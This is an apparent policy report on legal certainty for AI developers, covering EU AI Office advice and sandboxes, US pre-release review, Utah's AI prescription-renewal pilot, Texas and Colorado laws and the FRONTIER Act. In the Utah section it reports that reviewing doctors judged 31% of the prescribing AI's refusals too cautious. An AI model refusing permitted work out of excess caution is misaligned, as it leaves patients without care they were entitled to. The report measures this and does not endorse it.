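### What advice is worth when it does not bind

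Advice can save a developer a lot of money even if it provides no legal protection. Suppose a developer plans to have its own staff test a model and thinks there is a 40% chance that the Commission will object. Hiring outside testers during training would cost 3 million euros. If the developer waited and the Commission objected at release, the extra testing and delay would cost 10 million. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 4 million, so without advice the developer would hire the outside testers.

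Now suppose that the AI Office's informal answer matches the Commission's eventual position 90% of the time. There is a 42% chance that officials will tell the developer to hire outside testers. There is also a 4% chance that they will approve the plan and the Commission will object anyway. If the developer follows the advice, its expected cost is

0.42 × 3 million + 0.04 × 10 million = 1.66 million euros.

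Informal advice saves the developer 1.34 million euros. A binding answer would save 1.74 million, because the developer would no longer bear the cost of a mistaken approval. On these figures, about three-quarters of the benefit of a binding answer comes from knowing what officials think.

If the informal answer is right only 70% of the time, it saves 0.42 million euros, while a binding one would save 1.62 million. A binding answer therefore matters most when officials are likely to change their minds, as they may well be in the early years of a new law. But binding the Commission would also harm the public most in those years, because if it mistakenly approved inadequate testing for a model, it could not correct the mistake.

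### Voluntary review in the United States

In 2026 the US government also invited developers to consult it before releasing models, but it has kept the terms secret. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, required national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to design a framework under which a developer could ask whether its unreleased model qualified as "covered". According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the developer of a covered model would voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

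On paper, this is close to what a developer facing a capability trigger would want, because it offers a measured threshold and an official to ask about it before release. But the developer can't predict the result because the test is secret, and it can't take the test until the model exists.

The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing, and Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without authority from Congress. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Fable 5 had been on sale for three days.

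The action gave other developers little idea of what would trigger another. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and did not rest on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued that the export rules were a strained legal basis for the action. Anthropic was able to restore the models on 1 July.

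OpenAI consulted the government before it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the action against Anthropic turned a voluntary program into a licensing system in practice, though it accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

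The government finished its framework around 1 August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center's paper, noted in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown, among other things, which models the framework covers and who has access to it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the documents in September. The government then declined to produce key ones despite an agreement reached that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

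Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that, according to the letter refusing disclosure, the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, name partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest of these is dated 25 June, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished.

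### Did early contact make outcomes more predictable?

Consulting the government seems to have made OpenAI's disruption smaller and earlier than Anthropic's. OpenAI learned about the restriction before its launch, kept the model available to some customers and reportedly had approval for a wider release within 12 days. Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using, and waited 19 days to restore them.

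The comparison is weak evidence that early contact was the reason. Anthropic already had contact with the government, because both companies had offered models for voluntary pre-release testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Defense Department at the time. OpenAI decided two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, which gave it a strong reason to accept whatever officials asked.

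OpenAI also couldn't predict the result from its early contact with officials, since it had to change its launch plan after briefing them. Those 28 records span 12 weeks, which suggests a fairly regular practice. Companies that go through the process repeatedly may learn what the government wants, but a new developer can't learn from that practice while the framework and the records stay secret. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts about what companies would gain in return for access. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation.

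Europe has no public record of what developers have asked the AI Office during training or whether its later actions matched its advice. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents are weak evidence of this, because they are not penalties and both companies may have expected them. The comfort letters suggest that informal advice can become dependable when a regulator gives it often and rarely goes back on it. The AI Office has had little time to build such a reputation.

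American developers may face another obstacle in Europe. Conner's open questions include whether the US framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer that wanted the AI Office to examine a model during training might first need the US government's permission.

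## What does a regulatory sandbox protect, and can it cover a general-purpose agent?

A company that joins an EU regulatory sandbox can test an AI system under supervision without risking administrative fines under the AI Act, provided it keeps to an agreed plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith. It must still comply with the Act and pay for any harm it causes. Because the Act itself grants this protection, it is much firmer than the informal cooperation the AI Office offers during model training.

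A sandbox can cover an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks with little human help, if the company can describe those tasks in advance. It almost certainly doesn't shield the developer of the underlying model from fines for breaching systemic-risk duties, because the sandbox provisions concern AI systems, while a capability trigger imposes duties on model providers.

### From application to exit report

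A company first applies to a national authority. The authority has three months to decide, and sandboxes must be open to any provider that meets the entry criteria, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. The European Commission's *Article 58* page states that the Commission must set common rules on eligibility, monitoring and exit. Its draft rules would let small companies take part free and allow authorities to recover costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. The Commission had still not adopted the rules by April 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026).

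The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which covers the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods of the test. For a startup whose agent screens job applicants, the plan might let the agent rank candidates for 200 vacancies at three employers over six months, with a recruiter checking every rejection. Since the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, the sandbox plan must also include any plan for real-world testing.

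During the test, the authority advises the company on what the law requires. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes this as a way to work through new and complex legal questions before the system goes on sale. The authority can suspend the test or end the company's participation if a serious risk appears that the company can't reduce, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024).

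Article 59 also lets some participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to develop certain systems that serve a substantial public interest, such as disease detection. They must keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete it afterwards. A commercial hiring agent would probably not qualify.

When the test ends, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and their results. According to the text of Article 57(7) reproduced by Blue Note Logic, the authority must also give the company written proof of the activities it successfully completed, if the company asks. The company can use both documents in a later inspection or its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. Inspectors and assessment bodies must take the documents "positively into account" and speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent.

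The exit report therefore counts as evidence but creates no presumption of conformity. If it shows that recruiters overturned only 4% of the agent's rejections, an assessor might accept this as showing that the agent is accurate and not ask for a new trial. The assessor would still have to examine the agent's cybersecurity if the sandbox never tested it, and could fail the system.

### What the protection covers

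Under Article 57(12), as reproduced by activeMind.legal, authorities may not impose administrative fines on a participant for infringing the Act if the participant observes the plan and its terms and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection applies even if the test goes badly. If the hiring agent turns out to be biased against older applicants, the startup avoids a fine as long as it ran the test as agreed and followed the guidance in good faith.

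The protection can also extend to other laws. If a data protection authority actively helped supervise the test and gave guidance on compliance, it can't fine the startup under data protection law either, but an authority that took no part still can. The amended Act requires national authorities to involve data protection authorities whenever a system processes personal data, which should make such gaps less common.

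Participants remain liable for damage that the experiment causes to others. An applicant whom the agent unlawfully rejected can sue the startup, and the startup's good conduct in the sandbox is not a complete defense. The authority can also order the startup to correct the system, since Article 57(12) blocks only fines.

The sentence on liability covers "providers and prospective providers", but the sentence on fines mentions only "prospective providers". A company that already sells one version of its agent and is testing another might have to argue that it is still a prospective provider of the new version. That reading makes sense because sandboxes are for systems not yet on the market, but a cautious company would write it into the plan.

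For now, the protection from fines matters fairly little. Most of the Act's duties for AI systems begin when a company releases the system, and the Act largely exempts earlier research and testing, though not testing in real-world conditions. The main rules for high-risk uses such as hiring start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Member states had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but the July amendment moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. A company that enters a sandbox on that date will do so four months before the first of these high-risk rules applies. Until then, the protection mainly concerns the Act's bans and transparency duties.

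### Systems and models

Under the AI Act, an agent is a system, meaning a model combined with the software and tools that make it useful. The sandbox provisions fit the agent but not the model inside it. Article 57 describes a controlled environment for developing and testing "innovative AI systems", and protection from fines depends on following a national authority's guidance. Only the European Commission enforces the rules on models, and it fines their providers under Article 101, for which it has adopted a separate procedure.

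A model developer could make one respectable argument that the sandbox also protects it from fines under the model rules. The Act defines a "provider" to include a company that develops a general-purpose model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI* shows, and Article 57(12) rules out fines for infringements of "this Regulation" without excluding the model rules. On a literal reading, a developer that followed a national authority's guidance would be safe from every fine under the Act. But an authority that advised on a hiring agent gave no guidance on testing the model for its ability to help with biological weapons. No court has ruled on the argument, and a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

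Even if the argument succeeded, it would prevent only a fine. The developer would still have to meet all its systemic-risk duties while its agent was in the sandbox.

| What happens during the test of the hiring agent | Who could act | Does the sandbox protect the company? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks the Act's rules for AI systems | The authority running the sandbox | Yes, from a fine |
| The agent mishandles applicants' data | A data protection authority | From a fine, if that authority helped supervise and gave guidance |
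| The company uses the agent for work outside the plan | The authority running the sandbox | No |
| The agent rejects an applicant unlawfully | The applicant, in court | No |
| The model's developer has neglected a systemic risk | The Commission | Almost certainly not |

The need for a plan is also an obstacle for a general-purpose agent, because nobody could list beforehand every task people might give it, such as screening applicants, writing software or negotiating with suppliers. A plan broad enough to cover them all would give the authority little to supervise. A company will therefore probably test one use at a time, such as hiring. The authority would then learn a good deal about hiring but little about whether the agent could carry out a cyberattack, which is the kind of danger lawmakers wrote capability triggers to address.

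### The AI Office's possible sandbox

The July 2026 amendment lets the AI Office set up its own sandbox for the systems it supervises. These include most systems a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products.

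Which kind of sandbox covers an agent seems to depend on whether the company building it also developed the underlying model. A startup that builds a hiring agent on another company's model belongs in a national sandbox. If the model's developer builds the same agent, the AI Office supervises it, so it seems to fall outside the national sandboxes, which the amendment describes as covering systems "under their supervision". The companies with the most capable models may therefore have no sandbox for most of their own agents until the AI Office opens one.

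Under the amendment, the Office "may" establish a sandbox but doesn't have to, and no date applies. The law firm CMS, writing about the earlier proposal, expected one from 2028, but the adopted text dropped any such commitment. Small and medium-sized companies would get priority, so a large developer might wait longer.

If the sandbox opens, following the AI Office's guidance in good faith would protect a developer from the Office's fines over the agent, because the amendment treats the Office as the competent authority for this purpose. The developer would also learn how the officials who supervise its model think about risk. However, the sandbox provisions don't appear to stop those officials from acting on a dangerous capability they discover in the model during the test.

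National sandboxes may vary a great deal. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies three problems: building enough expertise, coordinating between authorities, and persuading companies to join. The European Parliament's researchers also warn that companies may choose the most lenient country. On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in every field, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Their non-binding recommendation envisages temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, which go further than the AI Act's protection from fines. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's September proposal for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

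### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah goes further than the EU by letting a company do things state law would otherwise forbid. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign a "regulatory mitigation" agreement with a company and the state agency that enforces the relevant law. These agreements can cover restitution to users, time to correct violations, and civil fines, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The first two were for a mental health app for teenagers and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions.

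The best-documented agreement is with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed despite the title, sets out the terms. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a fixed list, which includes antidepressants and blood thinners as well as vitamins. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

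A patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor.

In return for keeping to these terms, Doctronic gets a promise that Utah's Division of Professional Licensing won't act against it for unlicensed practice. The promise also covers a doctor whose only role is as the named prescriber, but not Doctronic's other services. Injured patients can still sue, other state bodies can still act, and federal law applies in full. Doctronic must also indemnify the Office and the Division against any claims that arise from the pilot.

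The protection lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. The Office can end it at any time, for any reason. If Doctronic breaks the terms and can't offer an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement is "nullified" and the Division can use its normal powers. The contract leaves unclear whether the Division could then punish Doctronic for earlier renewals that complied with the terms. Doctronic may not mention the agreement in advertising without permission, presumably because customers could mistake it for a state endorsement.

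The state phases in the AI's independence:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review under the signed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that the system's safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

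Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and the reviewing doctors considered 31% of these refusals too cautious.

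The 97% figure is somewhat biased in the system's favor. The second doctor reviewed only cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The doctors also worked with Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent review.

The sample is too small to show much about rare harms. If each of the first 250 patients made one request, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and neither doctor would have approved about five of them. Even if all 180 had gone straight to pharmacies without causing serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as one in 60, because at that rate 180 renewals would still cause no serious harm about 5% of the time. Doctors also checked every renewal before it went out, so the clean safety record reflects their work as well as the AI's.

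Seven months in, the pilot was still in phase one. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, far fewer than the signed agreement requires. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, which might explain the difference. The agreement was signed in October 2025, so if the 12-month term began then, it ended in October 2026 and the pilot now depends on its one extension. A short term protects the public from a bad experiment, but this one may have expired before anyone learned much about the AI working alone.

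Doctors objected to how the state had approved the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards, and called for an immediate suspension. Eleven of its 14 members had signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the pilot going and later set up a joint working group with the board.

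Doctronic also depends on restraint from federal officials, because Utah can't waive federal law. The Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That signal helps, but it is far less secure than the signed agreement with Utah. Other companies evidently find the arrangement attractive. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic.

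### Texas and Congress

Texas created a broader program in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources can let a company test an AI system for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause, without a license or other authorization that state law normally requires. The company must describe the system, assess its likely effects on consumers and explain how it will deal with any harm. It then reports quarterly on performance, risks and user feedback.

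During the test, the attorney general and state agencies can't punish the company for breaking a law that the program has waived. The program can't waive the Act's own bans, including those on systems designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. The Act also offers a defense, separate from the sandbox, to companies that follow a recognized risk framework.

Neither Utah nor Texas imposes duties based on a capability trigger or compute threshold, so their sandbox programs have no such duties to waive. The programs also cannot waive another state's law. A frontier developer that tested an agent in Texas would still have to meet California's requirements for a safety framework and incident reports.

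Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed a national version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. A company would ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver from federal rules that impede its AI product, and explain how it would manage the risks. The agency responsible for each rule would have a fixed time to respond, and if it missed the deadline, the office could assume it had no objection. The office's director could also overrule an agency that refused. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years.

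Ten years is a very long time to run an experiment on a technology whose leading models are replaced within a few months. The bill would also let a White House office override the agencies that know most about the risks in their fields. It does not appear to have passed either chamber, and if Congress doesn't enact it before the current session ends in early January 2027, Cruz will have to reintroduce it. As introduced, it would waive only federal rules, so developers would still have to comply with the California, New York and Illinois laws.

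### What researchers have measured

The best-known measurements come from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox in 2016 and admitted companies in groups. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) uses the staggered entry dates to compare companies that had already joined with similar ones that joined later. It also compares participants with matched companies that never joined. These comparisons reduce the bias from the regulator choosing promising applicants, who might have raised more money anyway.

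Companies that entered the sandbox later raised about 15% more capital than the comparison companies. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50% in relative terms (from 10% to 15%, for example), and they were also more likely to survive. Cornelli and colleagues attribute the funding effect partly to lower regulatory costs and partly to better information for investors, who can treat admission as a sign that the regulator has examined the company.

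These results are fairly good evidence that a sandbox helps young companies raise money, but not that it makes products safer or improves legal compliance, since capital raised measures neither. Investors might pay more for a company because its product has become safer or because it faces less risk of a fine, and the study can't separate the two. An AI developer with billions of dollars also needs the regulator's signal much less than a financial startup does.

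To find out whether sandboxes improve safety, researchers would have to compare later incidents, complaints or violations among participants with those at similar companies outside the sandbox. The European Parliament's researchers cite a World Bank study of financial sandboxes that found benefits for regulators, companies and consumers, but also a risk that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh those benefits. That risk seems especially relevant to AI, because regulators would need scarce technical staff to supervise even a narrow test.

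## What do US laws and bills offer for following a standard or passing an assessment?

A sandbox protects a company only during a supervised test. Some US states have offered longer-lasting protection to companies that follow a published standard or pass an outside assessment, but hardly any of it applies to a frontier developer's safety duties. Most of these defenses and presumptions concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending. California and New York require frontier developers to disclose how they use outside standards, but following those standards does not give them a general defense.

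| Measure | Legal effect | Against whom | What it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas's 2025 AI act | Defense to a civil penalty | State attorney general | AI built or used for banned purposes | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Affirmative defense | State attorney general | High-risk uses, such as hiring | Repealed before it took effect |
| Washington HB 2157 | Presumption of compliance | Whoever enforces the statute | Automated decisions | Bill |
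| California SB 53 | Following a designated federal rule counts as compliance | The state | Frontier models, for incident reporting only | In force, but depends on a designation |
| California SB 813 | Evidence of care | People who sue over harm | Developers that volunteer for assessment | Law, with criteria due by May 2027 |

### A defense for following a framework

The standard state lawmakers cite most often is the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It describes how an organization should identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI, but lets the organization decide how much risk to accept. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* surveys state laws that refer to voluntary standards like this one. Of the laws it covers, only the Texas act now offers an affirmative defense.

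Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), the Texas defense requires the defendant to have discovered the violation. A company can rely on discovery through feedback, testing or following state guidelines without adopting any framework. If it relies on an internal review, it must also substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. A company that complies with a framework but learns of its violation from the attorney general's letter doesn't seem to qualify. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, a law firm's summary, describes the defense more broadly, treating substantial compliance with a recognized framework as enough by itself.

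Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and penalties for a violation that can't be cured run from $80,000 to $200,000, according to Benesch, another law firm. These are small sums for a frontier developer. The act mostly bans systems built for a harmful purpose, so the defense offers little to a developer worried about what its model might turn out to be able to do. That developer may get more from a separate provision that bars the attorney general from seeking a penalty over a system that hasn't been deployed.

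Colorado's original act set more conditions for its defense. A company had to discover and cure the violation, comply with NIST's framework, the international standard ISO 42001 or an equivalent, and prove that it had done all of this. The act also required businesses that used high-risk AI to run a risk program based on the same standards, so they already had to do part of what the defense required.

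Colorado replaced its act before anyone could use the defense. A state working group dropped the references to outside standards from its proposed revision, as Fryc notes, and on 14 May 2026 the Governor signed a law replacing the whole act. The original was due to take effect on 30 June, according to Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that influence important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A company that had spent two years preparing to use the original defense got no protection from it.

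Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect companies from product liability lawsuits, which matter far more to a large developer than a Texas penalty. According to Fryc, to qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with "industry best practices" and file a data sheet with the attorney general. The sheet would cover the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. A business that only uses the system would need just a suitable risk framework.

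The data sheet would give the state useful information before an accident. But the "industry best practices" standard ties the required care to what other developers do. If they all test poorly for a dangerous ability, a developer that tests just as poorly could still claim the protection.

### A presumption of compliance

Washington's HB 2157 would require a company to prove less than an affirmative defense does. Fryc reports that the bill would presume developers and deployers compliant if they followed NIST's framework or ISO 42001. Deployers would also get a rebuttable presumption if they adopted a risk framework that conforms to either of these or to a similarly rigorous standard.

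The parties could still dispute whether the company followed the standard. Compliance with ISO 42001 is fairly easy to show, because an accredited auditor can certify it. NIST's framework has no pass mark or official certificate, so a company would have to persuade a court that its own version of the framework was good enough. It can also be unclear which standards qualify. New York's S 1169 would address this by letting the attorney general designate further acceptable standards, whereas Texas leaves a court to decide which frameworks count as "recognized".

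These measures suit companies that know what they will use AI for. A lender can adopt a framework, map the risks of its credit model and keep the records. A frontier developer could take similar steps, but none of these bills would make those steps a defense if it were accused of breaching California's or New York's duties for frontier developers.

### When a federal rule replaces a state rule

California's SB 53 offers frontier developers one form of protection. The California Office of Emergency Services, which receives their reports of serious incidents, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead of the state's reporting rules. The federal document must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those rules and aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require reports to California.

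A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to the Office. The law then deems it compliant with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. This is stronger than a presumption, because the state can't rebut it by showing that the developer missed a California deadline. However, breaking the federal requirements becomes a violation of California law, even if the federal document is only guidance. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the Office revokes the document's designation, which it must do if the document no longer qualifies.

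The provision doesn't cover the duties to publish a risk framework and a report on each new model. It also works only if there is a suitable federal document, and Congress has not yet passed a general incident-reporting law for frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would probably qualify on timing, because it sets a 72-hour deadline and California usually allows 15 days. But as introduced, it would also override California's reporting rules, so developers would not need the substitute.

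### An assessment as evidence

Senator Jerry McNerney's first version of California's SB 813, in 2025, would have given developers certified by a licensed IVO a much stronger defense against claims for personal injury and property damage. The final law treats an IVO's assessment only as evidence.

That may change the law only slightly. Fryc cites a federal court in Florida that had already accepted advisory guidelines as evidence of reasonable care, though "not conclusive" evidence. A licensed body's assessment should persuade a jury more than a developer's own account would, and the statute should prevent disputes over whether the jury may hear it. Otherwise, the developer is in roughly the same position as it would be without the statute.

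An assessment can also hurt the developer. Fryc lists cases in which following industry standards did not protect a company from punitive damages, including one where the company knew about a remaining risk and failed to warn people or fix it. If an IVO's report identifies a weakness and the developer releases the model unchanged, the report is strong evidence that the developer knew about the weakness.

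### Compulsory assessment under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require the largest developers to undergo outside assessment but would give them no legal protection for passing. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promised that it would give developers "clear rules of the road". The bill clearly defines who must comply, but it is much less clear about what would satisfy its requirements.

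Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large" frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenues and $10 billion in AI development spending. A company can forecast whether it will meet these thresholds from its training plan and its accounts.

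Large developers must publish a risk framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they did. Very large developers must also retain an IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. A developer that followed a weak framework could therefore pass the audit but should not pass the IVO's review.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan covering its tests and metrics, how it will prescribe corrective action and how it will keep up with new technology. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.

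The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if the plan turns out to be materially misleading, if the IVO departs from it in a way that seriously impairs its work, or if the IVO loses its independence, uses obsolete methods or breaches its other duties. The IVO also loses its license if models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation, unless it shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the models fell short because the developer failed to carry out the fix.

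Under the bill's definition, mitigation is acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $20 billion and the catastrophe it might cause would do $1 trillion of damage. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 3% the expected harm is $30 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish between these two probabilities, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A developer also can't settle before training whether its model will pass.

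The IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO then has a week to say whether it thinks that is enough. A developer that fails to retain an IVO, withholds access or misleads the government faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. But the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. Unless the Under Secretary's regulations add that requirement, a developer could openly reject the recommendations without breaching the assessment rules, although it must still meet the minimum requirements for its framework.

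### Who gets the legal protection

A favorable report creates no presumption that the developer complied with the act, no defense to a penalty and no protection from private lawsuits. The developer could still offer the report as evidence of care, as ordinary negligence law allows.

The bill instead protects the IVO. If a catastrophic risk from a model materializes, nobody can sue the IVO that assessed the model, as long as the IVO was licensed at the time. The only exception is for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Even that claim fails if the IVO acted consistently with its duties and the government's rules. If an IVO deliberately passed a dangerous model that then caused $5 billion of damage to computer systems but injured nobody, the victims could sue only the developer.

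There is a reasonable case for some immunity. An IVO might earn a few million dollars from an assessment, and few would accept the work if one mistake exposed them to a claim for billions. But the bill removes almost all of the IVO's liability, so its main remaining incentive to be careful is the threat of losing its license.

The bill would also protect developers from improvised federal action. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, first by a provisional order lasting up to 45 days and then by a renewable 90-day order. No federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on that ground in any other way. A developer could sue to block an order like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June if the government gave imminent catastrophe as a substantial reason for it. The government might avoid this limit by giving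 a different reason.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act also gives developers certainty because the Under Secretary may raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but may not lower them. If a developer plans a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, no regulator can bring it into scope by lowering a threshold, although Congress still could. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower the EU's threshold.

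An increase takes effect at least 180 days after the Under Secretary publishes the final regulation, and it applies only to obligations that arise from then on. Suppose the Under Secretary publishes an increase to 5 × 10^26 operations on 1 March 2028, and it takes effect on 28 August, the earliest date allowed. A developer that releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 June must publish a report on it, and the later increase won't excuse a failure to do so. If the developer releases the model in September instead, it doesn't have to publish a report.

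Legislatures usually give notice of a change and make it non-retroactive to protect people from new burdens. Here every permitted change removes a burden, so the delay before it takes effect mainly protects the public and the enforcers. The delay also lets developers plan and settles which law governs an old model, but it gives a developer whose model is close to the threshold a reason to postpone release for a few months.

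The ban on lower thresholds has a more serious drawback. The Under Secretary must aim to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms call for a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary could not cover advanced models that fall below the existing one, such as those Kaplan described.

### The gap before assessments begin

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors are targeting the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The word "new" could lead to disputes over whether the bill covers laws that states have already passed. SB 813 might survive either way, because its assessment is voluntary and imposes no duty on developers.

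Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would preempt state laws immediately, while the market for assessments would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines largely support this. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the day the New York and Illinois laws take effect, large developers would not have to publish federal risk frameworks until January 2028. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with capacity that month, very large developers would have until January 2029 to retain one, and the first report might not arrive until July 2029. Some federal requirements would apply sooner. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model from the start, and incident reporting should begin within about six months.

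Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June draft would have limited the override of state laws to three years. The override in the July bill has no end date, which Americans for Responsible Innovation also criticizes. A permanent override helps developers plan, but it would prevent states from acting if federal assessments turned out to be weak. A simple remedy would be to leave state duties in force until the matching federal duties begin.

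The group also objects that developers would weigh the benefits and risks themselves when deciding whether to release a dangerous model. The IVO would review that judgment, but only the Secretary could stop a release, and only if the risk was imminent. A model could therefore fail its assessment and still be released. The group further objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, but an employee who knew that a developer was ignoring its framework would often have no incident to report.

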